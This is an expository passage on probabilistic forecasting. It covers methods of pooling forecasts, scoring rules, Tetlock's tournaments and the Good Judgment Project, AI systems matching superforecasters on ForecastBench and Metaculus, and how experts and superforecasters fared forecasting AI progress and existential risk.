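A forecaster who has several probabilities for the same event, from different people or from her own models, also has to combine them. Suppose they are 1%, 10% and 50%. Their average is about 20%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1:99, 1:9 and 1:1, and the cube root of their product is about 0.104, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

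Which method is better depends on why the forecasts differ. If exactly one of them comes from a correct model and the forecaster doesn't know which, she should take the arithmetic average, weighted by how likely each model is to be correct, because this follows directly from the rules of probability. Ord and colleagues' formula is a weighted average of this kind. With the same weights, a geometric mean would have left the engineer's estimate of one in a billion almost unchanged, despite the possible flaw. Similarly, suppose one inspector gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one in a trillion. The geometric mean is about one in a million, but nobody should cross the bridge if there is a fair chance that the first inspector is right.

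The geometric mean is more suitable when every forecaster has some real evidence. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 1 in 1,000. The average is about 5%, and it stays at about 5% if the insider lowers the estimate to 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean falls from 1.0% to 0.3%, so it reflects what the insider knows.

Pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds also has an attractive property called external Bayesianity. If all the forecasters agree on the likelihood ratio of a new piece of evidence, they get the same result whether they pool their probabilities before or after updating. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 1% and 50%, and then see evidence that favours it by 9:1. The geometric mean of odds gives 47% in either order, while averaging the probabilities gives 75% if they pool first and 49% if they pool last. This isn't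 a decisive objection to averaging, though. If the two forecasts come from rival models, the model that gave 50% also gave the new evidence a higher probability, so it should now get more weight. With the updated weights, averaging gives 75% in either order.

The evidence from real forecasts mostly favours the geometric mean, by a small margin. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several methods on the answers that about 1,300 forecasters gave to 69 questions about world politics. The geometric mean of the odds beat both the plain average and the median. An earlier experiment with general-knowledge questions found little difference, but its probabilities were all between 5% and 95%, where the two methods give nearly the same result.

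Metaculus, a public forecasting website, provides a larger test. The measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. On 899 settled yes-or-no questions, the plain average scored 0.138 and the geometric mean 0.130. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.122 and 0.116, a larger gain than switching from the plain average to the geometric mean.

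Forecasters can often improve the pooled result by extremizing it, which means moving it further from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. This makes sense when people hold different information. Suppose five people start at even odds and each learns an independent clue that favours an event by 2:1. Each of them forecasts 67%, and either kind of average is also 67%. But someone who knew all five clues would put the odds at 32:1, or 97%. Raising the pooled odds to the fifth power gives that answer. If all five had learned the same clue, 67% would already be right, and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident.

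The right power therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which is usually unknown. Satopää's team found that extremizing improved their results, but the data were compatible with a best power from about 1.2 to 3.9. In 2021, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden used theory to derive a power that protects against the worst case, provided that each extra forecaster adds less new information than the one before. This power approaches 1.73 for large groups. On the Metaculus questions, it improved the score of the geometric mean from 0.116 to 0.111, as good as the best power chosen with hindsight. In a similar test on Metaculus, a power of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score and did worse on a measure that punishes confident errors more heavily.

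Extremizing makes a forecast more confident, while allowing for model error makes it less confident. Both adjustments can be right because they correct different mistakes. A single forecaster who relies on one argument tends to be too sure of it, whereas an average of many people's forecasts doesn't account for each person knowing something the others did not. A forecaster who combines several models of her own shouldn't extremize the result, since they probably draw on the same reading and have the same gaps.

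### Ranges instead of single numbers

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that argues for the plain average, starts with someone who would bet on a claim at 1% and against it at 10%, but would accept neither side of a bet in between. The plain average of the two probabilities is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. Some philosophers and statisticians would tell this person not to choose a single probability. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosophers James Joyce and Richard Bradley have developed theories of imprecise probability, in which a rational person may hold a set of credences for one claim.

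Each credence in the set is updated by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. For the invasion considered earlier, a prior between 2% and 20% and a likelihood ratio between 2 and 10 led to a posterior between 4% and 71%. A strict Bayesian would pick a number in that range. Joyce would say that the range itself is the right response to such vague evidence. Walley treats the two ends as buying and selling prices, like those for Karnofsky's imaginary ticket. In Bradley's account, a more important decision requires more confidence, so the person making it should consider a wider range of probabilities.

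A range of probabilities lets a forecaster distinguish a coin that testing has shown to be fair from an untested one, when a single estimate would be 50% for both. But a starting range of 0% to 100% doesn't work, because ordinary evidence would never narrow it. Even a range of 1% to 99% only narrows to about 9% to 99.9% after evidence that favours the claim by 10 to 1.

A stranger difficulty is called dilation. Suppose a forecaster is about to toss a fair coin, and her credence that two governments have secretly signed a treaty ranges from 10% to 90%. After the toss, an official who knows both facts offers to tell her whether they "match", meaning either heads and a treaty or tails and no treaty. If they match, the coin landed heads exactly when the treaty exists, so her credence in heads must now range from 10% to 90%. If they don't match, it landed heads exactly when there is no treaty,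 which gives the same range. She knows in advance that either answer will turn her precise 50% into a wide range, and she might even pay the official not to tell her.

Joyce accepts this result. He argues that once someone knows the coin matches the treaty, her opinion about the coin should be as vague as her opinion about the treaty. Someone with a precise credence of 50% in the treaty would stay at 50% for heads, but only because she chose that number. If she had chosen 30%, learning of a match would have moved her credence in heads to 30%. Joyce's reply is reasonable, but it is still odd that a person can expect to know less about a coin after hearing a true answer, whichever of the two answers it is.

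The objection from choice is more practical. Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, described two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But suppose a person's credence ranges from 10% to 80%, and she accepts a bet only if its expected value is positive across the whole range. At 80% the first bet has an expected loss of $5, and at 10% the second has an expected loss of $7.50. If she considers the bets one at a time, she will refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5, even though at every credence in her range at least one of them has a positive expected value.

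She can avoid this by planning for both bets together if she knows that the second is coming, but people who face a series of decisions often don't know what they will be offered next. A defender could add that refusing an occasional good bet is acceptable if it keeps her from acting on a meaningless number. How much she loses by refusing good bets depends on the width of the range, which she has to choose by judgement, just as she would have had to choose the size of a discount. A wide range also makes it harder to check her judgement afterwards. If she says that the chance of an invasion is between 4% and 71%, almost nothing that happens will show that she was wrong.

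## Scoring forecasts and what the tournaments found

A single probability is easier to check than a range, but one forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. If she gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, she may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in five that such an event occurs. Her record over many forecasts is more informative, and a scoring rule reduces that record to a number.

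Under the Brier score, a forecast of q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −log₂ q if the event happens and −log₂(1 − q) if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is her average penalty, so lower is better.

### Why honesty pays

Suppose she believes that the chance of an event is p but announces q. Her expected Brier score is

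p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her announcement affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so she expects the best score when she says what she believes. The logarithmic score has the same property. Announcing q increases her expected loss by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, which is zero only when they are equal.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

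The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of 6.6 bits. If she had said 99.99%, her Brier score would be almost the same, but her logarithmic score would double to 13.3 bits. At 100% it would be infinite, and so would her average, however good her other forecasts were. This is one reason most forecasting tournaments use the Brier score.

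### Calibration and resolution

Suppose seven out of ten events happen. One forecaster gave all ten a 70% chance, so she is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.21. Another gave 90% to the seven that happened and 20% to the three that didn't. He looks slightly worse calibrated, because all of his 90% events happened and none of his 20% events did, but his score is 0.019, about eleven times better than hers.

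Statisticians explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Scorers group the forecasts by stated probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. Variability depends only on the events and equals b(1 − b), where b is the overall share that happened. Here it is 0.21. The first forecaster has a calibration error of 0 and a resolution of 0, so her score equals the variability. The second has a calibration error of 0.019 and a resolution of 0.21, the highest possible.

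This makes it possible to test the charge of triviality with measurements. If a method provides only platitudes, its users may be well calibrated, but their resolution will be close to zero.

A good score may also mean only that the questions were easy. If 10% of the events on a list happen, anyone who says 10% every time will score 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.12 on that list does better than someone who always says 50%, which scores 0.25, but worse than someone who always repeats the base rate. Other simple baselines are predicting no change, extending the recent trend, and copying the price in a betting market. When forecasters choose their own questions, a fair comparison also has to adjust for how well other people did on the same questions.

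### Tetlock's experts

Few people had made such comparisons for political experts before Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock was struck by how fundamentally the respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed about its course. He asked 284 experts to put probabilities on political and economic events, collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question had three possible answers, such as growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

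People often cite the study as showing that top pundits do no better than a chimp throwing darts, which here means giving each answer the same probability. Scott Alexander adds on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, that a small subset of the experts did a little better than chance. Tetlock called them foxes, who know many things, and contrasted them with hedgehogs, who know one big thing. A hedgehog resembles a forecaster who uses a single model and doesn't allow for the chance that it is wrong. Even the foxes struggled to match simple statistical rules that extrapolated from past trends.

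### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock next studied whether people could learn to forecast better. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues describe such contests as a level playing field that shows who forecasts best on which topics. Their group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers.

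IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear device before a certain date and whether China's growth would exceed a given rate. Each question had to be precise enough for a judge to settle, and most had a yes-or-no answer. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time until a question closed. In the first two years, 199 questions closed, after being open for an average of 102 days.

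Tetlock and Gardner report that the Good Judgment Project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and its university rivals by 30% to 70%, after which IARPA dropped the rivals. These margins are for the project's pooled forecasts, not a typical volunteer's. The project gave more weight to people with good records when it pooled forecasts, then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%.

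Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, studied what helped individuals forecast better. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive training or not. They also gave the name superforecasters to the 60 best forecasters of the first year, about the top 2%, and put them into five elite teams. The researchers added up the squared gaps for both answers to each question, which gives twice the Brier score used above, so the table halves their second-year figures.

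| Second year | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone scored only slightly better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would earn on yes-or-no questions. The comparison is a little unfair to them because some questions had more than two possible answers. Everyone improved as the deadline approached and the outcome became clearer. The superforecasters did about as well in the first week as the untrained individuals did in the last week.

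The top 2% of forecasters in the first year did not fall back towards the average in the second, as they should have if they had only been lucky. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports the same result for two years running. But the researchers had put these people in teams with other top performers, and they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.4 for people working alone. The extra help and effort could have hidden some decline.

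Forecasters who worked alone provide better evidence of skill. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, repeatedly split each person's questions into two random halves and found that scores on the two halves correlated at 0.75. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that accuracy was consistent over time and that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all helped predict it.

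The volunteers were also well calibrated on the whole, though somewhat overconfident. They did worst when they claimed certainty. When they gave a forecast of 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time, and many never returned to correct the forecast.

A good method can still do badly on a particular question. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone.

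### An hour of training

The training took about 45 minutes at first and never more than an hour. It taught people to look for a reference class, average estimates from several sources, extend trends carefully, and watch for overconfidence and other common errors. In some seasons it also covered how much to change a forecast in response to evidence. Critics of Bayesianism call most of this advice common sense.

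Over the four seasons, training improved the scores of people working alone by between 6% and 12%, and the benefit of one short session lasted for months. In the first season, it improved the average score from 0.21 to 0.19. In the fourth, the trained and untrained groups spent about the same number of hours a week on forecasting, so the training did not work simply by getting people to put in more time. Because the researchers assigned the training at random, the gain can't be due to cleverer people choosing to take it. Educated volunteers evidently don't follow this advice reliably without a reminder.

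Training improved accuracy less than teamwork did. In the middle weeks of first-year questions, training lowered the score of people working alone from 0.20 to 0.18, while putting untrained people in teams lowered it to 0.165. Mellers and colleagues found that people with neither training nor a team were much less accurate than everyone else, so working in a team seems to have provided some of what the training taught.

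In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which lessons they had used to explain a forecast. Those who ticked "comparison classes" tended to be more accurate. Ticking the lesson on adjusting and updating forecasts was unrelated to accuracy. This is weak evidence, because people may tick "comparison classes" mainly on questions where a good base rate is easy to find, which may be easier questions.

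### How much precision a forecast can support

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues use this example in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) to introduce a test of whether numbers convey information that such phrases leave out.

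"The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment" took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and made them vaguer by rounding them. Rounding every forecast to 25% or 75% imitated an analyst who says only that something is likely or unlikely. Rounding to the midpoints of three equal ranges imitated low, medium and high confidence. The study also tried seven ranges, roughly the number of phrases US intelligence agencies use for likelihood.

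Rounding forecasts to two values made the Brier score on the median question 22% worse, rounding to three made it 7% worse, and rounding to seven made it 1.2% worse. Superforecasters' scores worsened by 142%, 55% and 10%. These percentages are large partly because their scores were so close to zero. If a forecaster gives an event a 98% chance and it happens, her score is 0.0004, and rounding her forecast to 75% raises it to 0.0625.

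Untrained people working alone scored about 10% worse when their numbers were replaced with "likely" or "unlikely", so the numbers did carry information. This holds even if, as Vaden Masrani claims, a number from anyone outside a select few measures only how confident that person feels. With seven ranges, these forecasters scored just 0.2% worse, which could be chance, so seven well-defined phrases would have been nearly as good as percentages for them.

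Among forecasts near 0% or 100%, rounding to seven ranges improved the typical result for forecasters as a whole, because it moved overconfident forecasts to about 7% or 93%, but it made the superforecasters' extreme forecasts worse. This supports discounting for overconfidence by default, but shows that people with a proven record shouldn't do so mechanically.

Friedman and colleagues rounded people's numerical forecasts after they had made them, and did not ask anyone to forecast in words. The experiment therefore shows what a numerical forecast loses when it is made less precise, but not whether people think differently when they have to give a number.

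### Small, frequent updates

Bayes' rule is a rule for revising beliefs, and Atanasov and colleagues examined how 515 of the project's volunteers revised their forecasts. The average person made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points between them. Superforecasters made five, with changes of 11 points. Scores were best among people who made frequent, small changes and worst among those who made rare, large ones. About 85% of the gap between these two groups came from better resolution and the rest from better calibration.

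Forecasters who updated often and those who made small updates both tended to be more accurate, but for different reasons. Frequent updaters were no better than others at the start of a question but improved more as it went on, and they read more news. Forecasters who made small updates scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning, and their first forecasts were already more accurate, so they had less to correct.

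On average, the volunteers reacted a little too weakly to the news, so telling people to make smaller updates would be a mistake. When the researchers recalculated the final forecasts as if every update had been 30% smaller, the scores got up to 4% worse. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%.

A different test suggested that the volunteers changed their forecasts too much on average. Since a Bayesian can't expect evidence to push her estimate, p, in a particular direction, her squared changes on a question must add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p). If she starts at 50% and follows a question until the answer is known, the total should average 0.25. Going straight from 50% to 100% gives 0.25, while going from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, then to 100% gives 0.61. One such path proves nothing, but a forecaster whose totals are too high over many questions is changing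 her estimates for reasons other than evidence. Only the volunteers who made small changes moved by about the right amount.

The two results are compatible if people respond too weakly to real news and also change their numbers for no good reason. Someone who forgets why she said 30% last week may say 45% today on the same facts.

### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to separate the sources of forecasting error. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in a person's forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is the part that doesn't.

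The researchers had designed the training, the teams and the elite teams mainly to reduce bias, but all three turned out to reduce noise. Commoncog, a blog about expertise, quotes Satopää's rule of thumb that noise reduction accounts for about half of the project's gain in accuracy. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* reports that training reduced noise a little, while teamwork reduced it a lot, gave people more information about questions that would soon close, and reduced bias on those with longer to run.

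This suggests a more modest reason to write down priors and likelihood ratios. A forecaster who works through the same steps every time is less likely to give different answers to the same question, even if her inputs are rough. A checklist or a second opinion might reduce this inconsistency just as well.

### Whether the results support Bayes

The tournament strongly supports the claim that probability estimates can be informative without a trusted model, but it offers much weaker support for Bayes' rule as a technique. Tetlock and Gardner acknowledge that few superforecasters calculate with it. The training combined several lessons, and no group of volunteers had to estimate likelihood ratios and multiply them. A direct test would assign some people to do this and others to start from a base rate and adjust by feel. The existing results are better evidence for using base rates as priors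 than for explicit updating.

The most accurate forecasters moved their probabilities by about as much as a Bayesian should, as we would expect if Yudkowsky is right that Bayes' rule is a law. But this doesn't show what method they used, because anyone whose forecasts are accurate at every stage will move their probabilities by about that much, whatever their method.

The tournament's design also limits what it can show. The superforecasters were a selected 2% of volunteers for months of unpaid or barely paid work, and teamwork improved their results. IARPA needed answers within the season, and the forecasts that Friedman's team studied came an average of 76 days before a question closed. IARPA also listed every possible answer to each question. Government analysts often have to work out which question to ask, a skill the tournament did not test.

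### Public records

Some members of the rationalist community score their own forecasts. Scott Alexander began making yearly predictions in 2014 and afterwards checked how many at each level of probability came true. The practice takes little effort and makes failures much harder to forget.

A single year's list of forecasts provides only a rough check of calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 events an 80% chance each. If she is perfectly calibrated and the events are independent, between 13 and 19 of them will happen about 96% of the time. If such events happen only 70% of the time, the total will still be in that range about 77% of the time. She needs several years of predictions to detect an error of this size. Predictions at 50% don't help, because she could have worded each one the opposite way.

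Lists of this kind also measure calibration much better than resolution. The author chooses the questions, can influence the outcomes of any personal ones, and usually has no rival answering the same questions. A person could get an excellent calibration chart by predicting mostly routine events.

Metaculus partly solves this problem, because many people answer the same questions and the site publishes the results. On the 899 settled questions used earlier to compare pooling methods, an average that gave recent forecasts more weight scored 0.122, about half the score from always forecasting 50%. But this score is for a crowd's combined forecast, and the crowd's members choose which questions to answer.

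### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on standard tournament questions, and most of their progress is recent. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the systems can't have seen the answers in training. In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every system. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* later reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

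AI systems appear to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, and combines forecasts from several models. Combining models reduces noise, much as teamwork did for the volunteer forecasters.

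Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* argues that AI systems keep improving but are being compared with human forecasts from 2024. The institute has to estimate statistically how those forecasters would do on newer questions, and it accepts that this estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

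ForecastBench uses two kinds of questions. Some come from data series such as share prices, where a computer has an advantage at looking up base rates. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that in April superforecasters still led on the market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better. By July, Cassi's system had passed them on those questions too.

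Entrants receive the current market price with each market question, so they can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used that price as a baseline. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number tested. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest, so their near tie may mainly show that both made good use of the same price.

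Metaculus offers a more recent comparison because its human professionals still take part. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten of them beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The professionals also beat a team of all 274 systems by 12 points, so pooling more forecasts doesn't help if most of them are poor.

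*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that such systems couldn't compete with the best humans. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

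These systems could make it easy to run the missing test of whether applying Bayes' rule improves forecasts. A researcher could give one model thousands of questions, tell it to calculate with explicit likelihood ratios on a random half, and compare its scores on the two halves.

Alexander thinks the next task is to find out how far their success extends to less conventional questions, such as conditional forecasts. An example is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. This kind of forecast is hard to score because nobody will see what the market would have done had the election gone the other way.

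## Long-range forecasts and the test case of AI progress

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters usually learned the answer to a question within a few months. Someone who answers a hundred such questions a year soon finds out whether she is well calibrated. If she forecasts what the world will be like in 2050, she must wait 24 years for her first result, and she may have changed her methods several times by then. Many rationalist writers nevertheless want numerical forecasts for such long-range questions, including when AI will outperform human experts and whether it will kill everyone.

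### How accuracy falls with time

Researchers have few long-range forecasts to score because few people wrote down numerical forecasts decades ago. Tetlock and Gardner report that in Tetlock's first study, political experts' accuracy declined towards chance by about five years out. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster for border changes. The researchers had deliberately chosen subjects that change slowly, which gave the forecasters a better chance.

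AI changes quickly, and small errors in an estimated growth rate compound. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks they can complete, judged by how long a human expert would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The horizon grows 4.5-fold in a year at the slower rate and 8-fold at the faster one, and 93-fold or 512-fold over three years. An error of six weeks in the doubling time therefore makes a forecast wrong by a factor of 1.8 after one year and 5.5 after three.

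### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. There were 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about dates as late as 2100. The institute wanted to know whether discussion would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, and whether people who forecast well over short periods hold a particular view of the distant future.

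*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a process with four stages. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group of experts or superforecasters, then joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be scored in 2022, the organisers paid bonuses for writing arguments that persuaded other people and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

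After four months, few people had changed their minds and the groups were still far apart. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. If each group had given the other's judgement on extinction the same weight as its own and taken the geometric mean of the odds, both would have ended at about 2.5%.

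The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but AI can't fully explain their disagreement. A commenter on the announcement noted that the experts put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This suggests that participants started with a general view of how dangerous the world is, and that arguments about any one technology could hardly change it.

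Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians. The lack of movement is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, when no outcome could prove them wrong for decades. Some participants gave more ordinary reasons. They had argued in writing with teammates who were mostly anonymous, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

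The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about AI, so a representative group of AI researchers might have given quite different numbers.

The institute separately surveyed the public and found that people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities and probably less sensitive to the wording, but nobody had tested this. Even if the wording changed their estimates by a factor of only 1,000, that would be much larger than the sixfold gap between 1% and 6%.

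### The first results

About three years after the tournament, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
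| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

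Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it only weakly outperformed the no-change rule and didn't outperform the trend rule. For a question like the price of hydrogen in two years, extending the trend may therefore work as well as asking a superforecaster. That method can't be used to forecast extinction, because there is no trend to extend.

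The institute also compared participants' accuracy on these 38 questions with their views of the long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The dispute therefore cannot be settled by trusting whichever side had the better short-term record. The experts were more accurate about AI progress, but a person can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will be dangerous. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

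### Todd's scorecard

Forecasts from 2024 and 2025 were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored about 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and anyone who had assumed that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

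| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
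| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other people's. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had dismissed as extreme, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

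Nearly everyone was surprised in September when AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the one on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public, put the experts' estimate at 60% by 2040.

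Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also thought about test scores in the wrong units. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from a high one.

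His scorecard overrepresents subjects that moved fast. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports smaller errors in one-year forecasts. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was 20 points, on a test of hacking skills. One-year forecasts were thus reasonably accurate on some of the same measures where two-year forecasts failed.

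The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the same panel from April and May 2026. Panelists forecast the longest time horizon an AI would reach by the end of the year, for tasks it completes 80% of the time. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

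The same survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Someone with these views would not reach even odds of AGI until about 2057, because she gives a 20% chance that it won't arrive this century. The superforecasters' median date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts had.

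### One error or many

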